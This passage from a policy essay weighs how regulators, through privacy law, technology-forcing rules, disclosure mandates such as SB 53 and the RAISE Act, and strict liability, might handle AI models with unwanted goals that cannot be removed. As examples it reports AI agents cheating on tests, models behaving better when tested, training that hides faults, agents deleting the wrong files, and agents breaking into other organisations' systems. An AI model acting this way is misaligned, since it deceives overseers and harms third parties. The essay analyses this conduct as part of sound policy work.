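The Irish commission closed one related complaint without testing OpenAI's claim about how thoroughly it could search its training data. A person in the Netherlands had asked OpenAI for all the personal data about them that it used in training. OpenAI replied that its training data had no index by person, so it could search for a specific identifier such as an email address but could not find every passage that mentioned someone. It searched for the complainant's email address, found nothing, and promised to filter their verified data out of future training. The commission asked the complainant to object if they were dissatisfied. It received no reply, perhaps because the complainant was content, and treated the case as settled almost two years after the original request, according to the Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025).

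#### What the Canadian regulators accepted

Canada's federal privacy commissioner and the regulators of Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta examined the same problem much more thoroughly. In a joint investigation from 2023 to May 2026, they interviewed OpenAI staff, tested ChatGPT themselves and asked what OpenAI did when someone requested a correction.

OpenAI said it first checked whether the information was about the person who had complained and whether ChatGPT had produced it. It might then try to correct the error by fine-tuning. If that failed, it put the person's details on a blocklist, and filters stopped ChatGPT from displaying those details or answering questions about them. OpenAI told the regulators that deleting the information from the model's weights was "not currently feasible", partly because it had no record of which text changed which weight.

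The regulators largely believed this. They accepted that OpenAI might find it "difficult, or almost impossible" to guarantee that ChatGPT would never repeat a known error, and that blocking might be the only workable alternative to correction. They still found that OpenAI had broken the law with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The company would block information only if it could verify that the information was about the person asking, which is often impossible for someone with a common name. It also gave no figures for how often it succeeded.

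OpenAI improved its methods while the investigation was under way. When someone reports an error, it can now prompt the model to search the web for current information before answering questions about that person. It can also block a single detail about a public figure and leave the accurate ones available. In 2024, OpenAI had told Schrems that it could not keep one wrong date out of ChatGPT's answers. By 2026 it had a tool that could more or less do this, although the tool does not change the model's weights. A regulator that accepts a firm's claim that nobody knows how to do something should therefore record the date of the claim and ask again later.

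The federal commissioner concluded that OpenAI had resolved the complaints about correction and deletion, on the condition that it keep putting resources into better solutions. The commissioner also counted in OpenAI's favour that it had retired GPT-3.5 in July 2024 and GPT-4 in April 2025. OpenAI had trained other models on data from which it had filtered more personal details, but it had not removed anyone's information from the retired ones.

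The commissioners of British Columbia and Alberta reached a harsher conclusion on a related point. Their statutes require consent for collecting personal information, and they found that OpenAI had not obtained consent for the text it gathered from the internet and could not obtain it. They saw no room in their laws to excuse this. Unlike the federal commissioner, they can issue orders, yet they joined the common recommendations and agreed to monitor OpenAI's progress. A product can stay on the market even when the law does not excuse the firm, because officials are reluctant to order its withdrawal, the only step that would fully comply.

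### Waiting for the technology

The UK's Online Safety Act, passed in 2023, deals with a similar problem by delaying the obligation. Section 121 allows Ofcom, the communications regulator, to order a platform to use a particular technology to find terrorist or child sexual abuse material. This is difficult for services with end-to-end encryption, because only the sender and the recipient can read the messages.

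The usual proposal is client-side scanning, in which software on the user's phone compares each message with a database of known illegal material before encrypting and sending it. In the bill's last stages, a minister told the House of Lords that Ofcom could order scanning only where it was technically feasible. TechRadar's *Ofcom wants to double down on file monitoring in 2026* describes the scanning plans as halted until it is.

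The Act itself holds Ofcom back by requiring accreditation. Ofcom, or someone it appoints, must first certify that a tool meets the government's minimum standards of accuracy, as Ofcom's *Consultation* explains. The government has admitted that no such technology exists yet, according to Index on Censorship's *Breaking Encryption is Legally Unworkable* (2025), a campaign document that opposes the power. The preparations have been slow. In its annual report for 2025, Ofcom still planned to send the government its advice on the accuracy standards in the spring of 2026. It published its guidance on using the power on 8 May 2026, according to A&O Shearman's *Ofcom publishes article detailing its 2026 priorities for online safety*, about two and a half years after the Act became law.

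An advantage of accreditation is that someone other than the firm tests whether the technology works, using a published standard. But accuracy is only part of the dispute. Engineers can already write software that scans a phone. The platforms object that messages would lose the privacy encryption is meant to provide, so their "cannot" is largely about what they and their users would lose. Ofcom cannot use a test of technical feasibility to decide how to weigh that loss, and people who agree on every technical fact may still disagree about whether scanning is feasible.

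Waiting for a tool to pass also gives firms little reason to hurry, and a platform that sells privacy is better off if none ever does. Parliament partly foresaw this and let Ofcom also order a provider to develop technology against child sexual abuse material, though not against terrorist material.

A similar rule for AI might forbid unwanted goals once somebody certifies a method for removing them. Until then developers could keep selling their models, and because they do much of the relevant research, they would have considerable influence over when a method was certified. The rule would be fair to a developer that truly could not comply, but it would do nothing for people harmed in the meantime.

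### Forcing firms to invent

A technology-forcing rule sets a standard that no existing technology meets and leaves firms to work out how to comply. Supporters of such rules distrust industry's claims that compliance is impossible, and the history of vinyl chloride gives them good reason.

#### Vinyl chloride

Manufacturers make PVC plastic from a gas called vinyl chloride. In the early 1970s American factories had a limit of 500 parts per million (ppm) in the air, although Dow Chemical had recommended 50 ppm in 1961. European experiments then found tumours in rats at 250 ppm. The American industry knew of this by January 1973 but kept it confidential for months. In January 1974 the manufacturer B. F. Goodrich reported that three workers from one PVC plant had died of a liver cancer so rare that it killed no more than 20 to 30 Americans a year. In *Society of the Plastics Industry v. Occupational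 Safety & Health Administration*, the judgment on the rule that followed, Clark (1975) counted 13 deaths and described a "course of continued procrastination".

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) imposed an emergency limit of 50 ppm in April 1974. Within days, a laboratory reported the same cancer in mice at 50 ppm. In October, OSHA therefore set a permanent limit of 1 ppm, averaged over eight hours, about the lowest level instruments could reliably detect.

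The Manufacturing Chemists' Association had already called any limit below 50 ppm "all but impossible to meet" and predicted the liquidation of a major industry, according to the Cry Wolf Project, which collects industry predictions of this kind. In court the manufacturers relied on a technical study, the Snell Report, which found "significant engineering uncertainty or infeasibility" below 2–5 ppm for plants that made the gas and below 10–15 ppm for plants that made PVC.

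But the report also estimated the cost of reaching the supposedly infeasible levels, which implies that they could be reached. Reaching 2–5 ppm would raise the price of vinyl chloride from 7.41 to 7.69 cents a pound, or about 4%. Reaching the lowest detectable level would raise it to 12.71 cents, or about 72%. With output at 5.2 billion pounds a year, that comes to roughly $15 million a year for the first target and $276 million for the second.

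OSHA replied that no manufacturer had installed all the available controls, so any estimate of the lowest achievable level was a guess. The court upheld the limit and found that OSHA may set standards that require new technology, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's summary, *Society of the Plastics Indus. v. OSHA*. The court gave the industry three more months, until 1 April 1975.

The industry complied with the vinyl chloride rule at a quarter of the expected cost, according to the Cry Wolf Project (1995). The project is a campaign that selects cases in which industry was wrong, so it is poor evidence of how often such predictions fail. But for vinyl chloride it cites the Office of Technology Assessment, a research office of the US Congress, which found in 1995 that the rule had cost far less than opponents predicted.

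#### Car exhaust

The US Clean Air Act of 1970 required carmakers to cut carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons by 90% in 1975 models, and nitrogen oxides by 90% in 1976 models. No car on sale came close to meeting these standards. Carmakers faced a penalty of up to $10,000 for each non-complying car they sold, which was more than most cars cost.

Congress also wrote into the Act a test for a firm's claim that it could not comply. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could grant a one-year delay only if the delay was essential to the public interest or public health and welfare, the firm had made all good-faith efforts, and the firm had shown that effective technology was not available. The National Academy of Sciences also had to study the question, and the EPA could not grant the delay if the Academy found that the technology was available. The test put the burden of proof on the firm, which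 had the information, and gave the EPA an independent second opinion.

The EPA refused a delay in 1972. A court sent the decision back the next year, partly because it thought wrongly refusing a delay, which might shut down much of the car industry, would do more harm than wrongly granting one. The EPA then gave the carmakers an extra year but set interim limits strict enough that most 1975 models had catalytic converters, which turn much of the pollution in exhaust into less harmful gases. After further postponements, the full hydrocarbon limit took effect with 1980 models and the carbon monoxide limit with 1981 models, while Congress relaxed the target for nitrogen oxides.

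The carmakers were therefore right that they could not meet the original dates, but they could do far more than they were doing, as Congress had believed. Engineers had worked on the idea of the converter since the 1950s, and one of the main obstacles was that lead in petrol ruined the catalyst. The EPA dealt with that by requiring petrol stations to sell unleaded fuel, a change that no carmaker could have made alone.

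#### Fuel that nobody made

In 2007 Congress tried something similar with cellulosic biofuel, which comes from grasses and farm waste. It required sales of 100 million gallons in 2010, 250 million in 2011 and 500 million in 2012, though nobody produced the fuel commercially at the time. Each year the EPA had to forecast production and lower the requirement to match. It forecast 5 million gallons for 2010 and 6.6 million for 2011, but producers made none in either year (Williams, 2013, *American Petroleum Institute v. Environmental Protection Agency*). For 2012 it forecast 8.65 million gallons, and producers made about 22,000 (*D.C. Circuit issues mixed ruling on biofuels targets*, 2013), roughly a quarter of 1% of the forecast.

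Oil refiners were required to buy the fuel, but it did not exist, so they had to buy waiver credits instead, as a refiners' trade association complained in Digital Refining's *Court strikes down cellulosic biofuel mandate, finds EPA exceeded statutory authority*. The court struck down the 2012 forecast because the EPA had deliberately favoured a high number to encourage the industry. Williams also objected to the scheme itself, which he summed up as "Do a good job, cellulosic fuel producers. If you fail, we'll fine your customers." He pointed out that the refiners paid the penalty, while the biofuel producers had the skill to make the fuel and would earn the profit.

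The EPA had relied heavily on what the producers said about their own plants. Firms that hope to sell an invention have as much reason to exaggerate what is possible as regulated firms have to deny it. AI developers can be in both positions, telling investors that a problem is nearly solved and regulators that nobody can solve it yet, so a regulator should ask to see both statements.

### Could a rule force developers to remove unwanted goals?

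The two rules that worked set a measurable standard, required technology that was within reach, and carried a penalty that firms took seriously. Unlike the biofuel quota, they also applied to firms with the skill to solve the problem. An order to remove a model's unwanted goal meets some of these conditions much better than others.

Nobody can yet measure a model's goals the way an inspector can sample the air in a factory or the exhaust of a car, so a rule would have to specify behaviour, for example the share of test runs in which the model cheats. Such a rule is workable, but a model may detect the test and behave better during it, much as Volkswagen's diesel cars did in emissions tests, even if nobody at the developer intended it. This risk hardly arose with vinyl chloride, because a gas is just as concentrated when an inspector is present. A strict target could even make matters worse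 if the easiest way to meet it is training that hides the fault. An independent body would have to write the tests, keep them secret and replace them often.

American courts do not require a regulator to show that an invention already exists. Williams explained that, where there are no theoretical objections, the regulator need only identify the major steps that remain and give plausible reasons to think that the industry can complete them in time. A requirement to reduce cheating would easily pass this test, since some developers already have low rates and further training has cut other kinds of misbehaviour. A requirement to remove a goal would be harder to justify. A regulator could name the steps: find the goal, find what in the weights or the training produces it, change that without ruining useful abilities, and confirm that nothing remains. But no one has a dependable method for the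 last step, and there is also a theoretical objection, that different goals can produce the same good behaviour in training. A deadline for removing a goal would therefore be more like the biofuel quota than the vinyl chloride limit.

A threatened penalty works only if firms expect the government to impose it. The $10,000 penalty was frightening, but enforcing it would have meant stopping the sale of most American cars, a step so drastic that the carmakers could reasonably expect delays, and they got them. Withdrawing a model that hundreds of millions of people use would create the same difficulty. European enforcement has not been much of a threat so far either. Italy's data protection authority fined OpenAI €15 million in 2024 for several breaches of the GDPR, but the Court of Rome annulled the decision in March 2026, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement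 in Europe*. A charge that rises with the measured rate of misbehaviour would be a more credible threat than a ban, because the regulator could collect it without taking the product away from everyone.

In terms of skill, AI is a better candidate for technology-forcing rules than biofuel was, because the leading developers train their own models and employ many of the people who study how to correct them. A hospital or bank that uses another company's model is closer to the refiners' position. Fining it for a goal in the model's weights would punish it for a failure it cannot repair, though it can still decide which model to buy and what to use it for.

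A forcing rule could therefore reasonably require developers to match the lowest misbehaviour rate any rival has achieved, and then to go lower by a fixed date. The first requirement would spread existing methods more than force new ones, but a wide gap between the best and worst models means this could prevent a lot of harm.

The vinyl chloride rule is a useful model for whatever fault remains. OSHA did not believe that every job in every plant could reach 1 ppm through engineering alone, so it required each firm to come as close to the limit as feasible controls allowed and to give workers respirators where the air was still above it. Under an equivalent rule, an AI developer would have to reduce the fault through training as far as known methods allow and add external safeguards against the rest. A developer could comply without knowing how to remove the goal, and the duty would grow stricter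 as methods improved.

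## Disclosure when the product stays the same

A firm that cannot remove a fault can still tell people about it, so an AI developer can obey a disclosure mandate without knowing how to repair its model. This makes disclosure a natural remedy to consider when a model has an unwanted goal, although it reduces harm only if somebody acts on the information.

Buyers can respond to a disclosure by avoiding the product, and the maker by changing it to escape a bad label. *The estimated impact of mandatory front-of-pack nutrition labelling policies on adult obesity* (2025), a modelling study of England, treats these as the two ways a food label affects health. If the maker does not know how to change the product, disclosure can work only through buyers avoiding it.

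### What food labels changed

*A Meta-Analysis of Food Labeling Effects on Consumer Diet Behaviors* (Shangguan, Afshin and colleagues, 2019) combined 60 studies, with about 2 million observations from 11 countries, to estimate how labels changed what people consumed and what manufacturers put in the food.

| What changed | Average effect of labels | Results combined |
|---|---|---|
| Calories people consumed | −6.6% | 31 |
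| Total fat people consumed | −10.6% | 13 |
| Other unhealthy choices | −13.0% | 16 |
| Vegetables people consumed | +13.5% | 5 |
| Sodium in products | −8.9% | 4 |
| Artificial trans fat in products | −64.3% | 3 |

Artificial trans fat, which manufacturers make by hardening vegetable oil, raises the risk of heart disease. US labels had to list it from 1 January 2006, and manufacturers then substantially reformulated their packaged foods to reduce or remove it, according to *How Much Can Product Reformulation Improve Diet Quality in Households with Children*. Reformulation protects even shoppers who never read labels, and the cut in trans fat was nearly five times as large as any change in what people chose to eat.

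Manufacturers could replace trans fat because other fats would serve the same purpose. Dariush Mozaffarian, the senior researcher on the meta-analysis, noted in Tufts Now's *Front and center* (2018) that trans fat and sodium are both additives, and suggested that firms can change additives more easily than natural ingredients. In the meta-analysis, labels had no significant effect on the calories, saturated fat or sugar in products.

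That pattern fits the idea that disclosure works best on what a maker can easily change, but the evidence is thin. Few studies looked at calories or sugar in products. The trans fat figure combines only three results, and could plausibly be anywhere from 37.5% to 91.1%. Many of the studies were not randomised, so something other than disclosure may have caused part of the fall.

Labels do not always lead to large changes in products. *Nutritional Content, Labelling and Marketing of Breakfast Cereals on the Belgian Market* describes a study in Chile, where manufacturers cut the relevant nutrients by no more than 5% before a label became mandatory, and one in New Zealand that found small improvements under a voluntary label. *Front-of-Package Nutrition Labeling and Its Impact on Food Industry Practices* reports that Denmark instead restricted the amount of trans fat in food in 2004, which by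 one estimate prevented 26.5 deaths from heart disease per 100,000 people a year.

### How the two effects combine

Let *a* be the share of buyers who leave because of a label, and *r* the share of the harmful ingredient that the maker removes. The harm that remains is

(1 − *a*)(1 − *r*)

of what it was before. If 10% of buyers leave and the maker removes 60% of the ingredient, 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 of the harm remains, so harm falls by 64%. If the maker can remove nothing, harm falls by 10%. To achieve the same 64% through avoidance alone, the label would have to drive away 64% of buyers, far more than the changes in diet that Shangguan and colleagues found.

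Harm falls by even 10% only if the buyers who leave switch to something harmless. If they choose a rival product with half as much of the ingredient, harm falls by only 5%, and if the rival product is just as harmful, harm does not fall at all.

### Restaurant hygiene grades

The best-known evidence that disclosure makes firms improve comes from Los Angeles. In November 1997 a local television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens. A month later the county voted to make restaurants display their hygiene inspection results as a letter grade in the window, with an A for a score of 90 or more. Inspectors had been visiting for years, but customers had seldom known the results.

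Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, compared inspections, restaurant revenue and hospital admissions before and after hygiene grade cards appeared in January 1998. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue did not depend on its hygiene score. Afterward, restaurants with an A took in about 5% more revenue than those with a B. Inspection scores rose by about 5%, and Jin and Leslie estimated that hospital admissions for food-related illness fell by 20%.

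The higher scores did not prove that kitchens were cleaner, because inspectors probably overlooked a small violation when a restaurant was a point short of an A. After the cards came in, a suspicious number of restaurants scored exactly 90. But violations involving the building, such as poor ventilation, are harder to overlook, and they also fell by the equivalent of 19%. Jin and Leslie also concluded that customers' moves to cleaner restaurants could not account for the whole fall in illness, so restaurants must have improved.

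The finding about illness has not held up well. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, extended the hospital data from five years to 26. Southern California had a large salmonella outbreak that peaked around 1994, and admissions were already falling before the cards arrived. When they applied the original method to nearby counties that had not changed their grading, they found nearly the same apparent effect. Los Angeles County had only about 300 to 430 such admissions a year, few enough for one outbreak to distort the trend.

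Jin and Leslie (2019) defended the fall relative to California as a whole in their reply, but acknowledged that it was not significant when they compared Los Angeles with the rest of Southern California. They suggested that the cards might have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties too. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, questioned this explanation, which would require the cards to have helped neighbouring counties almost at once and about as much as Los Angeles itself. A regulator should not count on the 20% fall. Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue, which still suggest that customers notice a simple grade and that restaurants respond.

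A restaurant owner who gets a B on a health inspection also receives a list of violations and knows how to fix them, but an AI developer with a bad grade may have no such list.

### What AI developers must publish

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, became law in September 2025. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Both laws apply to "frontier" models, which they define as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

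The table lists the main duties of those large developers, based on AGORA's text of *California SB 53* (2025) and the New York State Senate's text of the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*.

| What the developer must report | California | New York | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risks | Review at least yearly | Review at least yearly | The public, with redactions |
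| For each new model it releases, the intended uses and a summary of risk assessments and their results | By the release date | By the release date | The public, with redactions |
| Risks from models it uses internally | Normally every three months | Normally every three months | State officials |
| Critical safety incidents | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | State officials, who publish anonymised totals each year |

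A developer can satisfy the second duty with a system card, the document in which developers commonly describe a new model's tests, abilities and safeguards. A system card may include much more than the law requires.

The law's requirements are narrow. Both statutes define a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve certain conduct, such as helping to make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human supervision, or escaping the developer's control. A developer whose agents cheat on 8% of ordinary tasks need not publish that figure unless it bears on a risk of this size.

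The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow too. It covers catastrophic harm, death or injury caused by loss of control of a model or by theft of or tampering with its weights, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring. An agent could break into another company's computers without meeting any of these tests. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the first such attack by OpenAI's agents, in July 2026. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called the omission a mistake.

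### Who can use the information

Customers can switch to a different model, which could reduce cheating a good deal because rates differ so much between developers. If 10% of the customers of a model that cheats in 8.0% of runs moved to one that cheats in 0.8%, cheating among the original customers would fall by 9%. But customers would need comparable figures to choose between models. Every restaurant in Los Angeles received its grade on the same scale, while SB 53 and the RAISE Act let each developer choose its own tests and describe the results in its own way.

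Customers who stay can also use the model more carefully, much as a doctor who reads a warning on a drug may withhold it from certain patients. A company that knows an agent sometimes deletes the wrong files can block it from deleting anything. If 10% of customers leave and the rest halve their exposure, harm falls by 55% with no change to the model. But careful use takes effort and knowledge that many customers lack, and anyone who ignores the warning is still exposed to the fault. The European taskforce on ChatGPT thought that OpenAI's warnings were useful but did not cure inaccurate answers.

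Regulators see more than customers do because they receive the confidential reports, but their power to respond is limited. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that fails to publish or report required information, makes a misleading statement or breaks its own framework. New York's limit is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Both states penalize developers for breaking the disclosure rules or their own commitments, so a developer that accurately describes a dangerous model may not have committed a violation.

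An insurer could charge a developer or its customers more for a riskier model, or refuse to cover it. To set a price, it must know how often the model will cause losses and how large they will be. A summary of a developer's risk assessment may give neither. Even a measured rate of misbehaviour is hard to convert into an expected number of claims, because real tasks may give the model far fewer opportunities to misbehave than tests do.

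A detailed system card is probably most useful to researchers, who can look for the cause of a fault and test possible repairs. A summary that leaves out the method is less useful to them.

### A better figure without a better model

Disclosure also gives developers a reason to improve their models, and they can often reduce a fault they cannot remove. If a developer cuts misbehaviour by 30% and 10% of its customers leave, harm falls by 37%. That is less than the 64% in the food example, but more than the 10% from avoidance alone.

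However, a developer benefits from a better published figure whether or not the model is any better. Leslie similarly thought that grading American health insurers might lead them to change their behaviour to suit the grade, even where its criteria were wrong for them (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2005). In Los Angeles the inspectors apparently distorted the measure, and in AI, training can distort it without anyone intending that.

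Google's accidental training run illustrates how badly this could go. Suppose a label had reported the 61% fall in cheating-related terms, while actual cheating had risen by 26%, as the model's solutions suggested, and 10% of customers had left. Going by the label, total cheating would have fallen by 65%, when it had really risen by 13%. Customers who had left might come back. A disclosure mandate for unwanted goals therefore needs secret, independent tests as much as a technology-forcing rule does.

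### When the people harmed are not the customers

Diners who read a restaurant's hygiene grade are protecting their own health, but someone who buys an AI agent may read an accurate warning and buy it anyway because the harm will fall on others.

Suppose an agent saves a company $100 a month and causes an average of $150 a month in damage to other people's computers. A label that fully discloses the damage changes neither number. The company still gains $100 a month by using the agent, although it and the computers' owners together lose $50. The company might stop out of conscience, or because it fears bad publicity or a lawsuit, but the label alone gives it no financial reason to. Similarly, a label about car exhaust would mostly have informed drivers of fumes that other people breathed, and Congress set limits on exhaust instead.

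Organisations whose systems an AI agent might attack cannot protect themselves by refusing to buy it. Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security exercises, before any buyer could have chosen to avoid them. The California Attorney General's Office raised a similar concern in *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) when it sued OpenAI, alleging that the company had endangered the public by developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. It argued that the public "should not be forced to bear the cost of protecting themselves".

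Potential victims could use a warning to strengthen their defences, but only if it reaches them in time and describes the danger. In California and New York, reports about internal use go to officials in confidence. This protects trade secrets and security, but it also keeps the reports from potential victims.

### What disclosure can still achieve

Disclosure may do more good by influencing decisions inside the firm than by affecting sales. Both statutes require a large developer to describe in its framework how it reviews its risk assessments when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively itself. A developer that must publish a summary of its assessment results has to do the assessments first, and its managers will find it harder to claim later that they weren't told about the risks. They may decide to withhold the model, which they can do without knowing how to fix it.

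A published framework can also bind the developer. If a developer promises in its framework not to release a model that fails a certain test, releasing one breaks the law. But the promise must be specific enough to enforce, and the developer decides how to word it. The fine is also small, since California's maximum for a single violation is about 0.2% of a year's revenue even for a developer just above the $500 million revenue threshold.

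Publishing a fault can also help other developers find or avoid it. Google's account of its training run let them learn from the mistake without making it themselves. Incident reports could show officials which faults recur across companies, even if the public sees only totals.

Legislators can use the same evidence to write stricter rules. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) write in *Trust but Verify* that AI changes so quickly that early rules may be wrong, but that waiting leaves people exposed. They see SB 53 as a way to gather evidence in the meantime, with companies disclosing how they manage risks and government checking what they say. For example, a rule requiring every developer to match the lowest misbehaviour rate in the industry would need reliable and comparable data on those rates. This is a good argument for disclosure as a first step, provided that legislators go on to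 write the stricter rules.

### Why a developer might prefer not to look

A developer can disclose only the risks it knows about. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that liability is likely to discourage developers from investigating and disclosing new risks. Ramakrishnan finds this especially worrying because society relies heavily on developers to discover and reduce those risks.

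The incentive to test is likely to be weaker when the developer cannot repair the product. A carmaker that tests its brakes can redesign them if it finds a defect and avoid most of the claims, so the test pays for itself. An AI developer that finds an unwanted goal that it cannot remove may have to give up sales, pay for safeguards, or release the model with a record showing that it knew about the goal. If it never tests, it keeps the sales and creates no such record. A court may still regard the failure to test as careless, but a victim may find it hard to prove what a test would have found.

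SB 53 and the RAISE Act partly counter this incentive. They require large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks and what they found, and they penalise misleading statements. California also protects employees responsible for addressing these risks if they report a serious danger to the authorities. Confidential reporting makes candour less risky for developers, because rivals and potential plaintiffs cannot obtain the reports through public-records requests, but customers, insurers and outside researchers cannot use them either.

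None of this guarantees that a developer will look hard for faults. Ramakrishnan therefore wants government bodies or credibly neutral experts to have the power to ensure that developers investigate properly. An outside evaluator with enough access can search for a fault that the developer would rather not find. California and New York, however, require developers only to disclose how far they involved outside evaluators, and a developer may involve none. Earlier versions of both bills made outside evaluation mandatory, but legislators removed the requirement, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a comparison of such laws by an American think tank. Illinois had also enacted a law of this kind by October 2026, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), and it kept the requirement.

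## Compensation when no precaution reduces the harm

Disclosure does not compensate people a product has already harmed. A redress scheme repays them, and if it repays enough of them, it also makes the harmful practice unprofitable. For about two decades, British lenders sold payment protection insurance (PPI), which was meant to cover a borrower's loan repayments after illness or redundancy. Many buyers could never have claimed on it or did not know they had bought it. The lenders eventually paid back about £38 billion, usually by refunding the premiums with interest.

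Suppose a lender earned £1,000 from each worthless policy it sold and had to refund £1,500 whenever a customer complained. Selling the policy would be profitable on average only if fewer than two-thirds of customers complained. If more did, the lender would do better not to sell the policy, and could stop immediately.

A developer that pays for harm caused by a model's unwanted goal has no practice it can drop to remove the goal, which stays in the model's weights. Payment can therefore reduce future harm only if it leads the developer to use the model less or look for a repair.

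### How liability shrinks an activity

If no precaution works, the chance of an accident in Shavell's model, *p(x)*, stays the same whatever amount *x* the firm spends on care. The best *x* is then zero, and the firm can choose only its level of activity.

Suppose a developer deploys *s* units of a model, where a unit might be a thousand agents, and earns 100*s* − 5*s*² million dollars a year. Each extra unit earns less than the one before because the most valuable uses come first. Each unit also causes other people an expected harm of $40 million a year, which no known precaution reduces.

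Under negligence, the developer owes nothing unless the court treats the release itself as careless. It adds units until one more would earn nothing (100 − 10*s* = 0), so it deploys 10. It earns 500, other people lose 400, and society gains a net 100.

Under strict liability the developer pays 40 for each unit, so it deploys units until one more would earn only 40. That happens when 100 − 10*s* = 40, at 6 units. It earns 420, pays 240 to victims and keeps 180, which is also society's gain. Liability removes four units that together earned 80 and did 160 of harm, but it leaves the other six as dangerous as before.

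Suppose someone discovers a precaution that costs 5 per unit and halves the harm from 40 to 20. Under strict liability, each unit now costs the developer 25 instead of 40, so it deploys 7.5 units. Under negligence, a court would expect the developer to take the precaution, so it spends the 5 and owes nothing for the remaining harm.

| | Units deployed | Developer's profit | Expected harm | Society's net gain |
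|---|---|---|---|---|
| No precaution, negligence | 10 | 500 | 400 | 100 |
| No precaution, strict liability | 6 | 180 | 240 | 180 |
| Precaution, negligence | 9.5 | 451.25 | 190 | 261.25 |
| Precaution, strict liability | 7.5 | 281.25 | 150 | 281.25 |

Strict liability alone raises society's gain from 100 to 180, and the precaution adds another 101.25. A strictly liable developer's profit rises by the same 101.25, so it has the right incentive to look for the precaution. Under negligence, the discovery would lower its profit by 48.75, because it would then have to pay for a precaution that nobody could have expected of it before. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil 2024) similarly argues that negligence requires only established safety practices, while strict liability also rewards a developer for finding new ones.

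Because a fix would be worth 101.25 a year to the developer, a research project with a one-in-five chance of finding one would be worth up to about 20 for each year that the fix stayed useful. If five developers had the same fault and the same figures, a fix would be worth about 506 a year to them in total, but a developer that paid for the research would gain only its own 101.25 unless it could charge the others. Weil accepts that liability does not solve this problem and suggests prizes, subsidies and government research to help with it.

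Strict liability is also easier for a court to apply. Shavell explains that the court needs to measure only the harm, whereas under negligence it must also determine what care was best and what care the firm took. This is an advantage when the firm takes most of its care during training runs that outsiders never see. The drawback is that a plaintiff who need not prove fault has less reason to look for evidence of what the developer knew. Ramakrishnan takes this drawback seriously but notes that plaintiffs in the first chatbot lawsuits have looked for such evidence anyway, since juries tend to award more against a firm that behaved badly.

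### Benefits that go to other people

The example assumes the developer collects all the benefits of its model. Ramakrishnan objects to strict liability mainly because developers often don't. An openly released model that can find security flaws may help some attackers, but it may help many more people protect their systems, and most of them will pay the developer nothing. A developer that must pay for all the harm but collects only part of the benefit may hold back too much.

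Which rule does better depends on the size of the uncollected benefit. In the example without a precaution, suppose each unit also gives other people a benefit of 20. Strict liability then leads to too little deployment and negligence to too much, but both errors reduce society's gain by the same amount, leaving it at 300 under either rule. If the uncollected benefit is below 20, strict liability does better. If it is 30, the best level is 9 units, and negligence comes closer to it, with a gain of 400 compared with 360 under strict liability.

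Weil would keep strict liability and subsidise the benefits directly. This works in the example, where a subsidy of 30 per unit would lead a strictly liable developer to deploy 9 units. The government would need to know which uses of AI benefit outsiders and by how much. But excusing developers from liability for harm is also a subsidy, and it goes to harmful uses as readily as to beneficial ones.

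American courts apply strict liability to a few abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with dynamite, that remain seriously risky however careful everyone is. Tech Policy Press' *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* argues for putting advanced AI in the same category. Ramakrishnan doubts that judges would agree, partly because one of their tests is whether the activity is uncommon, and powerful models are spreading quickly. A legislature could settle the matter by statute, and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, has drafted a bill to do so. Its *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) summarises the bill.

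### When the firm cannot pay

The Future of Life Institute supports its bill by arguing that one failure of a powerful model could do more damage than any victim, customer or insurer could absorb. If so, the developer probably could not absorb it either, and the most the developer can lose is its assets.

Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer with less than $1 trillion in assets that can release a model in two ways. One carries a 1% risk of causing $1 trillion in damage. The other is more profitable but carries a 1% risk of causing $5 trillion in damage. Under strict liability, the developer has no financial reason to prefer the safer release, because either disaster would bankrupt it.

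Anthropic's finances give an idea of the sums. It had about $131 billion on hand in October 2026, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the company's filing for its first public sale of shares. In *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 17 November, Anthropic planned to sell about 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each. That would raise between $56 billion and $63 billion before costs and bring the total to around $190 billion.

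A developer with $190 billion to lose would expect to lose $1.9 billion from a 1% risk of ruin, whichever release it chose. The expected harm to everyone else would be $10 billion from the safer release and $50 billion from the riskier one. If the riskier release earned even $1 billion more, the developer would gain by choosing it. Cash on hand is only a rough guide to what a company could pay, since the company may have other assets, but victims might also have to share the money with other creditors. Anthropic had made $750 billion in computing commitments, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026).

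The same problem weakens liability's effect on how much a developer deploys. If the developer in the worked example could pay only a quarter of the harm, it would pay 10 per unit instead of 40. It would deploy 9 units, and society's gain would be 135, which is between the gains under negligence and full strict liability but closer to the gain under negligence.

#### Would negligence do better?

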